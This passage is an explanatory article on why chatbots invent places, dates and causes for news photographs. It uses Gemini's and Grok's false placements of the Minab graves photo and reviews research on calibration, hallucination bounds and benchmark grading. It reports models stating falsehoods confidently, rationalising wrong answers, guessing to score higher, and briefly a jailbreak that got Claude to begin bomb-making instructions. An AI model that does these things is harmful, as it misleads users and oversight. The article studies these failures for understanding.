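# Invented details in AI answers about events the model cannot identify

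## What it means to invent the details of an event

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Most of them now also accept images, and people ask them what a photograph, a video clip or a news report shows. A model that cannot identify the event often names a town, a date, a culprit or a cause anyway. An *invented detail* is a specific place, date, person, number or cause that a model states without knowing it or having evidence for it. Invented details are a kind of hallucination, which *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) defines as a statement that does not match established knowledge or the material the user supplied.

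Doctors used the word "confabulation" long before computer scientists did. They used it for the false memories that some patients produce, without meaning to deceive, to fill a gap in what they remember. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) compares such human errors with those of AI models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for wrong answers that recur no matter how the question is phrased.

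On 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. On 2 March, Reuters published an aerial photograph of graves being prepared for the victims, which Iran's foreign minister also posted. Tess McClure reported in the Guardian on 17 March 2026 that Gemini placed the photograph in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, after the 2023 earthquake, while Grok placed it in a Jakarta cemetery in 2021. When challenged, Gemini changed its answer to Gaza, then to Tehran, then to the aftermath of an earthquake in southern Iran. According to the AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery* page, researchers confirmed the real location from satellite imagery. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, also confirmed it by matching pictures of the burial site with Google Maps.

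Gemini's second-to-last answer placed the event in the right country but the wrong city. Its last answer got the part of the country right but gave the wrong disaster.

When the errors appeared, people were already disputing whether the photograph was real. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some Iranian opposition accounts abroad had dismissed it as AI-generated, leaving victims of the strike to prove that their dead were real.

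Models have since become much better at working out where a photograph comes from. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested them for the investigative group Bellingcat and found big improvements, but still regard human investigators as key. These improvements leave fewer pictures that a model cannot place, but they don't settle what it should answer about those. Several chatbots were still repeating misinformation about fake images and false claims when the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) questioned them this summer.

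### The fields of an event report

An event report is like a form with separate fields for what happened, where, when, who did it and why. The person filling it in may know one field exactly, have narrowed another down, and know nothing about a third.

The Minab photograph by itself shows little about the event beyond rows of fresh graves. Identifying the place and date requires outside evidence, such as a matching satellite image or an earlier publication. The photograph doesn't show what caused the deaths or who was responsible. Fluent prose hides these differences, because a sentence like "graves for victims of the 2023 earthquake in Kahramanmaraş" states the event, place, year and cause in the same tone.

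Fact-checkers work through a similar form. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024) describes the "5 Pillars" framework, which has them ask whether someone has used the image before, who made it, when, where and with what motivation. *COVE* (2025) turns much of this into a template for a language model, which reads a caption and fills in the people, objects, event, date, location, motivation and source. Where the caption contains nothing on a field, the model must write "not enough information". The template also warns the model not to assume a motivation that the caption leaves out. (Motivation there means the photographer's reason for taking the picture, which is a different thing from a perpetrator's reason for an attack. A model that runs the two together has already gone wrong.)

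Researchers have studied dates and places more than any other details, and a guess at either is likely to be wrong. *NewsRECON* (2026) criticises earlier tests for letting a model choose from a short list of date and place pairs. A real news photograph could come from any of thousands of dates and even more places.

People who compile databases of political violence have long worked with incomplete information, and they have developed ways to record what they don't know. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) sets out the rules for the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list of deadly incidents since 1989. Each entry has a code for how precisely the coders know the location. Code 1 means the exact location, and code 2 means a spot within 25 kilometres of a known point. Codes 3 and 4 mean that the coders know only the district or the province, and code 6 means only the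 country. Dates have a similar scale, from the exact day to a range of up to a year. For deaths, the coders enter low, best and high estimates.

Every entry in this system needs a point on the map, so when the coders know only the province, they typically enter the coordinates of its centre, in the same format as for an incident they can place in a village. A user who reads the coordinates but skips the code gets *false precision*, an answer more specific than the knowledge or evidence behind it. ACLED, another conflict database, sensibly records unnamed groups as unnamed, but it enters 0 deaths when it has no information on deaths. Users cannot tell from that column alone whether an attack killed no one or the number of deaths is unknown.

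### Four ways to answer one question

*Granularity* is how fine or broad an answer is. For a place, the usual steps are city, region, country and continent. Suppose someone shows a model the Minab photograph and asks only where it comes from. The replies below differ in granularity and in how much the model commits to.

| Reply | Example | Result for the Minab photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "This is a cemetery in Tehran." | Wrong |
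| Coarser | "This is in Iran." | Right, and still useful |
| Hedged but exact | "This is probably Gaza." | Wrong, with a sign of doubt |
| Abstention | "I cannot tell where this is." | Neither right nor wrong |

A *coarser answer* is less specific but still informative. *Abstention* means declining to answer. A model that actually recognises the cemetery in Minab should name it, and should give a coarser answer or abstain only when it doesn't.

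A hedged reply is the weakest of the cautious options. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, point out that words like "probably" leave the factual claim unchanged. Their example is Einstein's birthday, March 14, 1879. If a model answers "probably March 10, 1879", the reader cannot tell whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. The answer "1879" is less specific but true.

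Ellinger and Groh worked with short factual questions, so applying their point to news events is an inference, though it seems a safe one. "Probably Gaza" could mean that the model has good reason to think the event happened in a war zone but is unsure which one, or that it has no idea where it happened. The word "probably" is also easily lost when an editor copies the place into a caption or a program extracts place names from the answer.

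Hedges are still useful once the answer is at the right level of detail. Ellinger and Groh suggest combining the two methods, since the level of detail changes what the answer contains and a hedge shows the reader how far to trust what remains. In March, a good reply would have been "Probably Iran, I can't tell which town."

Abstaining also has a drawback. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly vouched for an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping. Microsoft's Copilot did far better by replying that it had insufficient evidence, but ChatGPT and Gemini correctly rejected the picture outright. A system that always abstained would have avoided an error about the photograph, but it would not have helped anyone.

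### Where an answer comes from, and how sure the model is

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in vast amounts of text from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Facts enter the parameters along the way, because the word after "Einstein was born in" is easier to predict if the parameters somehow encode the answer. The finished model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Models that accept images turn them into numbers and process these along with the words.

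*Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. The model learns how to answer questions and when to decline them. It may also learn to guess when it is unsure, because common ways of training and grading models reward a guess over an admission of doubt, as Ellinger and Groh note.

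*Confidence* is the probability that a model assigns to an answer being right. The model may state it ("I'm 70% sure"), or a researcher may estimate it from the model's behaviour, for instance by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer returns. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and results. If a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and about 70 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. In symbols, perfect calibration means that

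P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

for every value of p. This is a weaker property than it may sound. A model that names a city with 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and it still misleads its reader seven times out of ten if it states the city as plain fact. Good calibration makes it possible to know when to hold back, and something else has to make the model do it.

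Confidence also depends on how specific the answer is. Every photograph from Minab is a photograph from Iran, so "Iran" must be at least as probable as "Minab". Suppose a model is shown a picture of a flood 20 times and names Valencia 7 times, other Spanish towns 10 times and Portuguese towns 3 times. Its estimated confidence is 35% for Valencia and 85% for Spain. "Valencia" is a bad answer to print even though it is the model's most frequent one, while "Spain" is a decent answer. Going broader never lowers the probability, but probability cannot be the only aim, because "somewhere on Earth" is certain to be right and tells the reader nothing.

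Gemini's changing answers about Minab look a little like such a series, but Gemini gave them one after another as the user challenged it. Each may have been a reaction to the user's objection, so they shouldn't be used to estimate a probability. Still, Turkey, Gaza and Iran share no region narrower than the Middle East, and a model in that position can do little more than decline to say where the event happened.

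Agreement between answers doesn't prove that they are true. Ellinger and Groh warn that a model can repeatedly reproduce a false association from its training data with high confidence. So they used agreement only to decide how specific an answer should be, and checked correctness against outside references.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

A wrong place name in a chatbot's reply can arise in several ways, and they call for different repairs.

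Sometimes the model makes the detail up. The clearest examples come from questions that have no true answer. Ravichander and colleagues asked models about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. A model that describes such a meeting has no source for the details. The researchers call this kind of error "fabrication", meaning that neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one was in the pretraining data. The remedy is for the model to give a less specific answer or to abstain.

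In other cases the model repeats a falsehood that a person or another program wrote first. Ravichander and colleagues traced errors to pretraining text and found that the non-existent software packages that models recommend often appear there word for word. News events also produce new falsehoods for models to repeat. DW, the German broadcaster, debunked posts claiming that footage of the Minab school showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Alt News traced another claim, that the graves were from "Indonesia during Covid", to an Indian influencer's post of 3 March, which drew more than 600,000 views. That claim is strikingly similar to Grok's about a Jakarta cemetery in 2021. Grok may have picked up the story from posts like this one, the influencer may have got it from a chatbot, or the two may have arrived at it separately; Grok's answer alone isn't enough to tell which. Teaching a model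 to admit ignorance would do little to prevent copied claims, because the model does have a source and needs a better way to judge it.

In a bad inference, the model draws the wrong conclusion from real clues. In 2025 Grok identified a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza as a picture taken in Iraq in 2014, DW reported. In *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, AAP FactCheck found no match for the supposed original, but did find a Reuters photograph of a Yazidi girl fleeing Sinjar, in Iraq, who vaguely resembles the girl in Gaza. If that photograph was the source of the error, Grok drew far too strong a conclusion from the resemblance. Gemini's mention of Kahramanmaraş may also be a bad inference, since there was a real earthquake there and mass graves followed it. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, has a category for mix-ups between periods,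 people or events, separate from failed recall and fabrication. The useful repair for this kind of error is to check the reasoning by considering what else could fit the clues.

Some questions about an event are still unsettled. In the first days after the strike on the school, DW reported that Iranian officials blamed Israel and the United States, that Israel denied responsibility, and that it could not independently verify the accusations. Death tolls also differed, from around 150 in a UN report to at least 165 in Iranian state media. A good answer at that point would have given the range and identified who was accusing whom. The culprit was publicly identified only later. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that some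 personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. A chatbot that named the United States in early March would have turned out to be right, but it would have presented as established fact something reporters could not yet confirm.

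## Why a model produces a specific detail it does not know

A model invents details even at the end of pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified setting that this would happen even if the training text contained no errors. Later rewards for guessing make invented details more common.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its researchers, as its first example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. Birthdays suit the argument because they follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot work it out from the person's name or job.

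### Writing is harder than judging

A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and neither would one that only recited its training text. A proof that models err therefore has to be about models that have learned how language is distributed. Kalai and colleagues construct such a proof by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

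V is the set of valid statements, and E is the set of plausible but false ones. In the judging task, half of the items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and the other half are false statements picked at random from E. Any language model can be used for this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is accepted if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and rejected otherwise.

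The proof is short enough to follow in words. Suppose the model accepts a fraction f of the false items and rejects a fraction m of the valid ones. Its error rate on the quiz is then (f + m)/2. Now let the same model write freely:

- Each false statement that it accepted has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of these at least a fraction f of the time.
- The valid statements that it rejected make up a fraction m of ordinary text. A model that matches ordinary text will spend about the same fraction of its own output on statements with such low probabilities. Valid statements can use up only |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. False statements get the rest.

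Adding the two gives the bound:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. It is a weak form of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. If δ were large, the model could predict the training text better by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down, and pretraining adjusts the model to make such improvements.

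So a model that misjudges 10% of the quiz items will write falsehoods nearly 20% of the time, provided that δ is small and false statements far outnumber valid ones. A birthday question has 364 false answers for each true one, but a yes-or-no question has only one, so the formula guarantees nothing there. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple choice. Most questions about an unidentified photograph are closer to the birthday case, because the photograph might show any of thousands of towns.

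### Facts that appear once

A model's error rate on the quiz depends on the kind of fact. Models learn spelling well because it follows rules. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the *singleton rate*, the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples.

Counting the facts that appear only once in the training text is useful, even if the model could memorise them, because the count gives an estimate of how many facts the model has never seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings include 20 species seen only once, about one in five of the next sightings should be of a species not yet on the list. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later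 will be new to the model, and it will get nearly all of those wrong if it answers.

The full version subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. If 20 million of 100 million birthday statements are singletons, the singleton rate is 20%, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%. If δ is close to zero, the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate of about 20% in this case, so the bound is nearly as tight as possible. At the same singleton rate, the bound falls to just under 8% with a million statements and no longer guarantees any errors with 10,000.

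Applying this to news events is a natural inference. Thousands of articles cover a bombing in a capital city, while a landslide in a mountain village may get one. If many events appear only once in the training text, there must be many similar events that never appear in it.

### Why errors are not inevitable

The bound rests on the simplifying assumption that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. It also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the text covers. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when any of these last three assumptions fails. The assumption that answers are random fails for photographs, because road signs, vegetation and building styles narrow down the place, and a model that reads such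 clues well can make fewer errors than the bound.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version, which left out questions and "I don't know" replies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their basic bound becomes uninformative once the training text is too large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it, although a further assumption removes this limit. These are all mathematical results about idealised models. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical".

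The 2023 result applies only to calibrated language models. Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of an uncalibrated model that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It doesn't write like its training text, so its δ is large and the bound doesn't require it to make errors. An assistant can depart from its training text in the same way. Pretraining pushes a model to answer as often as people do in writing, but developers can then train it to answer less often.

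The proof is compatible with the idea that good calibration helps a model hold back, because the two use "calibration" differently. In the proof, it means that the model's output matches its training text, and the rate at which the model writes falsehoods follows from that match. In the other sense, it means that the model's confidence in each possible answer matches how likely that answer is to be right. A model calibrated in this sense can decline to answer when its best answer has a probability of 1 in 365.

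### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

The proof treats a model as a long list of probabilities, but other researchers have looked inside the network to see what happens when a model lacks an answer. Ferrando and three co-authors (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into many individual patterns. Some of these patterns indicate whether the model recognises an athlete, a film or another named thing as one it can recall facts about. The researchers altered these patterns and made the model refuse questions about things it did know, which shows that the patterns help determine the answer.

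Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. A pathway that leads to "I can't answer" is on by default. When a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, patterns for "known entity" become active and suppress the refusal. When the user asks about an unknown "Michael Batkin", nothing suppresses the refusal, so Claude declines.

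To test this explanation, the researchers activated the "known answer" patterns while Claude was processing the question about Batkin. Claude then answered, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. Turning down the patterns for "unknown name" or "can't answer" also made it hallucinate.

The same failure can happen without any tampering. According to Anthropic, Claude may recognise a name but know nothing else about the person. Recognising the name can then switch off the refusal even though Claude has no fact to give instead. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the check for a familiar name seems to run separately from the retrieval of facts about it, so one can succeed when the other fails.

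Questions about events seem well suited to triggering this failure, although Anthropic's example concerns a person. If someone asks who was behind last night's explosion in Beirut, the city's name is familiar because it appears often in any model's training data, but the model may have no information about the explosion.

Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short questions. The finding also comes from one model, which is now old. Still, the intervention is good evidence that this model invented answers partly because its check for familiarity was faulty.

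### Internal signals track recall more than truth

If a model's network produces a distinct signal when the model lacks an answer, a developer could detect that signal and block the reply. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this works for one kind of error and mostly fails for another.

Researchers gave two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence, where the model picks the next word. A large change in the model's predictions meant the answer had depended on what the network associates with the name. They labeled a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

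An unassociated error looks like filler. For an obscure person called Brenda Johnston, the model might complete the sentence with "Portland". An associated error looks more like "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training text, and the same link would give the right answer to a question about where he taught law. (He was born in Honolulu.)

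The researchers then tried to use the network's internal activity to tell wrong answers from right ones. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. In LLaMA, the best method scored 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.69 on associated ones. The probability that the model gave to its own answer scored 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49, about chance, on associated ones.

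Training the models to refuse had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused nearly 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal signals mainly show whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. They acknowledge that associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how they sorted the errors, but the two also looked alike in tests they had not used to sort the errors.

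Most errors in the experiment were of the detectable kind. Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers overall, but their share rose with the subject's popularity, from about 1% among the least-read subjects on Wikipedia to about 29% among the most-read. If the same pattern holds for events as for people, a model's errors about an obscure village should be easier to detect than its confusion of one famous war with another.

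### How well models know what they know

Larger commercial models have some idea of what they know. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked each model a trivia question, such as which city the singer David Soul comes from, and asked in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer. Using separate conversations kept the model's answer to the trivia question from influencing its report of whether it knew.

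A raw count of how often the two replies match can mislead. A model that gets 90% of the questions right can score 90% by always claiming to know. Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from psychology called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of "yes, I know" when the answer is right) − z(share of "yes, I know" when it is wrong)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If the model claims knowledge as often when it is wrong as when it is right, d′ is 0. Park and colleagues treat a d′ of 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect. The two middle columns below are calculated from the rates they published.

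| Model | Answers right | Claims to know when right | Claims to know when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

Gemini had the highest raw match of the three, at 91%, but it claimed to know the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong. Claude claimed knowledge less often, but it also denied knowing the answer to about one in six of the questions it got right. The developers have since released stronger models, so the exact figures are out of date.

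Small open models did worse, scoring from 0.04 to 0.64. Additional training raised their scores to between 0.89 and 1.02, about level with the commercial models or slightly above. Park and colleagues also taught a model invented facts first, and found that the additional training helped it judge its knowledge of those facts too. The model had therefore learned more than which trivia questions tend to be hard.

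Yona, Geva and Matias are more pessimistic about what such signals can do in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly because they know more facts, while their ability to tell what they know from what they don't has improved much less. They distinguish calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

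In the reviewed studies, AUROC for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them, and that share drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

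These results are more consistent than they seem. Under the standard assumption that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 0.95 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. The best commercial models that Park and colleagues tested therefore fall inside the range that Yona and colleagues consider too weak. Cheang and colleagues suggest a reason, since some false answers look just like recalled facts inside the model. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can ever get much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they present this as a conjecture, and the question is open.

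A model can also know only part of an answer. Ellinger and Groh asked models when and where well-known people were born and died. Ministral 3 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, got 38% of the dates right. When they shortened its more specific dates to the year, 75% of all its dates were right. Shortening its places to the country raised accuracy from 44% to 64%. The model often gave the right year or country but added a wrong day or town.

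### One word after another

Because a model writes its reply word by word, it can turn a weak guess into a firm statement. Suppose it begins with "This photograph shows the burial of earthquake victims". The reply could still go on to say that the place is unclear. But if the next word is "in", nearly all of the probability for what follows goes to place names, and the model writes one of them even if the most likely name has a probability of only 15%.

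The next details depend on that choice. Suppose the model has written "Turkey" with a probability of 15% and now gives "2023" a probability of 95%, because a famous earthquake struck Turkey that year. The chance that both are right is 0.15 × 0.95, or about 14%. Anyone who looks only at the year's probability will think the model is sure, but the 95% applies only if the place is Turkey.

Anthropic observed this kind of commitment when its researchers tricked Claude into spelling out the word "bomb" from the first letters of other words and then explaining how to make one. Once Claude had begun a sentence, patterns that favour correct grammar and consistency pushed it to finish, even when other parts of the network had detected that it should refuse, so it refused only at the start of the next sentence. The pressure to complete a sentence should be much the same in a caption, so a model may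 add a place name for the same reason, though this is an inference.

Kalai and colleagues warn against putting too much blame on word-by-word writing. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and that their own proof does not use word-by-word prediction. A model can in principle avoid starting a sentence that it lacks the knowledge to finish. Anthropic found that Claude does plan ahead in at least one setting. Before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, its network had already picked out a possible last word, "rabbit". Word-by-word writing is therefore better seen as worsening the effects of a gap in knowledge than as the original cause of invented details.

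A model may also justify an error in the text it writes afterward. Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute, and included a suggested answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion, writing intermediate steps that looked like a calculation and led to that answer. Similarly, a model that names Turkey early in a reply may go on to describe the soil, the clothing and the shape of the graves as typical of Turkey, and a reader will take these details for the evidence behind the identification.

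Longer reasoning before the answer does not reliably prevent invented details. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which it increased hallucinations and made models less willing to abstain, and they suspect that models rationalise wrong answers to complete the task. But reasoning clearly helps when the model can work out the answer from what it has been given. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Reasoning is therefore more likely to help with a photograph that shows a legible shop sign than with one that shows only bare earth, which, like a question about a birthday the model does not know, gives it little to work from.

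### What people write when they don't know

A model also learns from pretraining when people admit ignorance in writing. In Kalai and colleagues' setting, each question in the training text is followed by an answer with some probability and otherwise by "I don't know", and a calibrated model reproduces that proportion. The model will therefore rarely admit ignorance about a kind of fact if writers rarely do.

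In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language used in China until the early 20th century, and did not train it further to answer questions. Then they showed it descriptions of real historical events, of events that never happened, and of real events with an invented action added. In one description of the last kind, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did, and also presents the art of flying.

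The model's *perplexity*, which is high when a text is hard for it to predict, averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. So the model's predictions separated real history from fiction, at least on average. Some of the difference may come from implausible content rather than knowledge of history, since a poet who teaches flying would surprise even someone who knows nothing of Su Shi.

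The model's wording did not reflect this awareness. It used phrases such as "I do not know" in 8.3% of its replies to familiar kinds of question and in only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones. The researchers trace this to the old texts, in which officials often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed and confident answer. The model had learned the phrase as a form of politeness. Chen and colleagues call the difference only suggestive, because it comes from successive snapshots of a single training run.

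The researchers repeated the tests on English and Japanese models. Six of the eight models predicted real history better than invented history, but none learned to express doubt when it lacked knowledge. This fits Anthropic's account, in which Claude refuses by default because it was trained against hallucination. Training on text alone would not be expected to produce that default.

News writing may teach a similar habit for events. A news story nearly always states where something happened, usually in its first sentence, and an agency photograph's caption typically gives the place and date. Editors rarely write captions saying that a picture's location is unknown, and most pictures that no one could place never got a caption, so a model's training data contains few examples of what to write about them. This explanation is an inference from work by Chen and colleagues, who used historical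 texts and small models and did not study news.

Journalists write "unidentified gunmen", "the cause of the fire is under investigation" and "no group has claimed responsibility". If models pick up such conventions, they should admit ignorance about perpetrators and causes more readily than about places and dates, and researchers could test whether they do. For a more direct test, researchers could train two models on the same news stories, but edit some of the stories differently for each model. They would delete the place for one model and, for the other, replace it with a statement that the place is unknown. They would then compare how often each model invents a place.

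The level of detail may also come from the training text. Biographies normally give a full date of birth, so a model that has learned only the year was still trained mostly on sentences that include the day and month. That would explain Ministral's needlessly exact dates, although Ellinger and Groh did not test this.

### Pictures of events newer than the training data

A photograph of an event that happened after the model's training text was collected raises several of these problems at once. The model has not learned the true answer, but it has learned about many older events that look similar. No experiment described here used such photographs, so what follows is an inference from the work on text.

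A model compares its candidates with one another. Suppose a picture of fresh graves fits one old earthquake poorly and another old disaster only a quarter as well. If the model considers only these two, the first gets 80% of the probability and the second 20%. The 80% means only that the earthquake is the better of two poor matches, though it looks like strong evidence. The model would need to assign substantial probability to a third possibility, that the picture shows something it has never read about. It gets little practice at this from captions, because their writers knew what they were looking at.

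Dates are skewed in the same way. In training text that ends in 2025, "2023" appears next to the word "earthquake" many times and "2026" hardly ever. When a sentence calls for a year, the model is therefore very likely to produce an old one. Kalai and colleagues list the general problem, in which users' questions differ from the training text, among the causes of error that their main bound does not cover.

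A familiar scene may then keep the model from declining to answer. The model can associate rows of graves or a collapsed apartment block with a well-known disaster as strongly as it associates Obama's name with Chicago. If images work as names do in Cheang and colleagues' experiment, the network's activity will look like ordinary recall, and a detector that relies on that activity will probably not flag the answer. The Minab photograph fits this explanation because Gemini and Grok both first named events that were years old, but Grok could also have copied its answer from other people's posts.

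A picture of a new event still shows things that have not changed since the training text ended, such as the script on a sign, the plants and the style of the buildings, and a model can use these to name a country or region. It could not have learned the event's name, its exact date or who was responsible, so it needs an outside source for those details.

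## How grading and human feedback reward specific guesses

After pretraining alone, a model tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible details. Developers can teach it not to do this in post-training, but on the tests they usually use to measure progress, a model gets no credit for admitting that it doesn't know.

Most of these tests use *binary grading*, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention. In OpenAI's announcement of their research, Kalai and colleagues imagine asking a model for a birthday it doesn't know. Guessing "September 10" gives the model a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while saying "I don't know" guarantees zero. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about 27 points without knowing any of the birthdays, while one that always abstained would get none.

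If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score of guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score of abstaining = 0

Binary grading gives zero to both wrong answers and abstentions, so a guess can never score below an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. Every question has an answer that earns the point, and the number of possible answers is finite, so at least one must have a probability above zero of being correct. The result holds however the model works, including when a model searches the web and finds nothing useful.

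### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of grading is by examining ten benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a multiple-choice science test; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software; and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers dozens of academic fields.

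The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way should get a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors should get a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with an invented detail.

Some tests do give credit for saying that the answer can't be known. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But this test appears on a separate safety leaderboard, while the same organisation's main leaderboard uses five tests that give little or no credit for such an answer. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the count describes only mid-2025 because leaderboards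 change quickly.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

OpenAI's announcement compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row below is calculated from the other rows.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, when it gave an answer | 46% | 24% |

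By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. It got two more questions right in every hundred, and 49 more wrong.

A rerun showed that o4-mini's higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini's came from guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave both models the SimpleQA questions under two conditions. When the prompt didn't mention grading, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

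When GPT-5-mini started guessing, its share of unanswered questions fell by about 62 percentage points. Its share of right answers rose by about 6 points and its share of wrong answers by about 56, so leaving those questions unanswered had been the better choice.

The same article tests whether scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. Four leading models of the time answered every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

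| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
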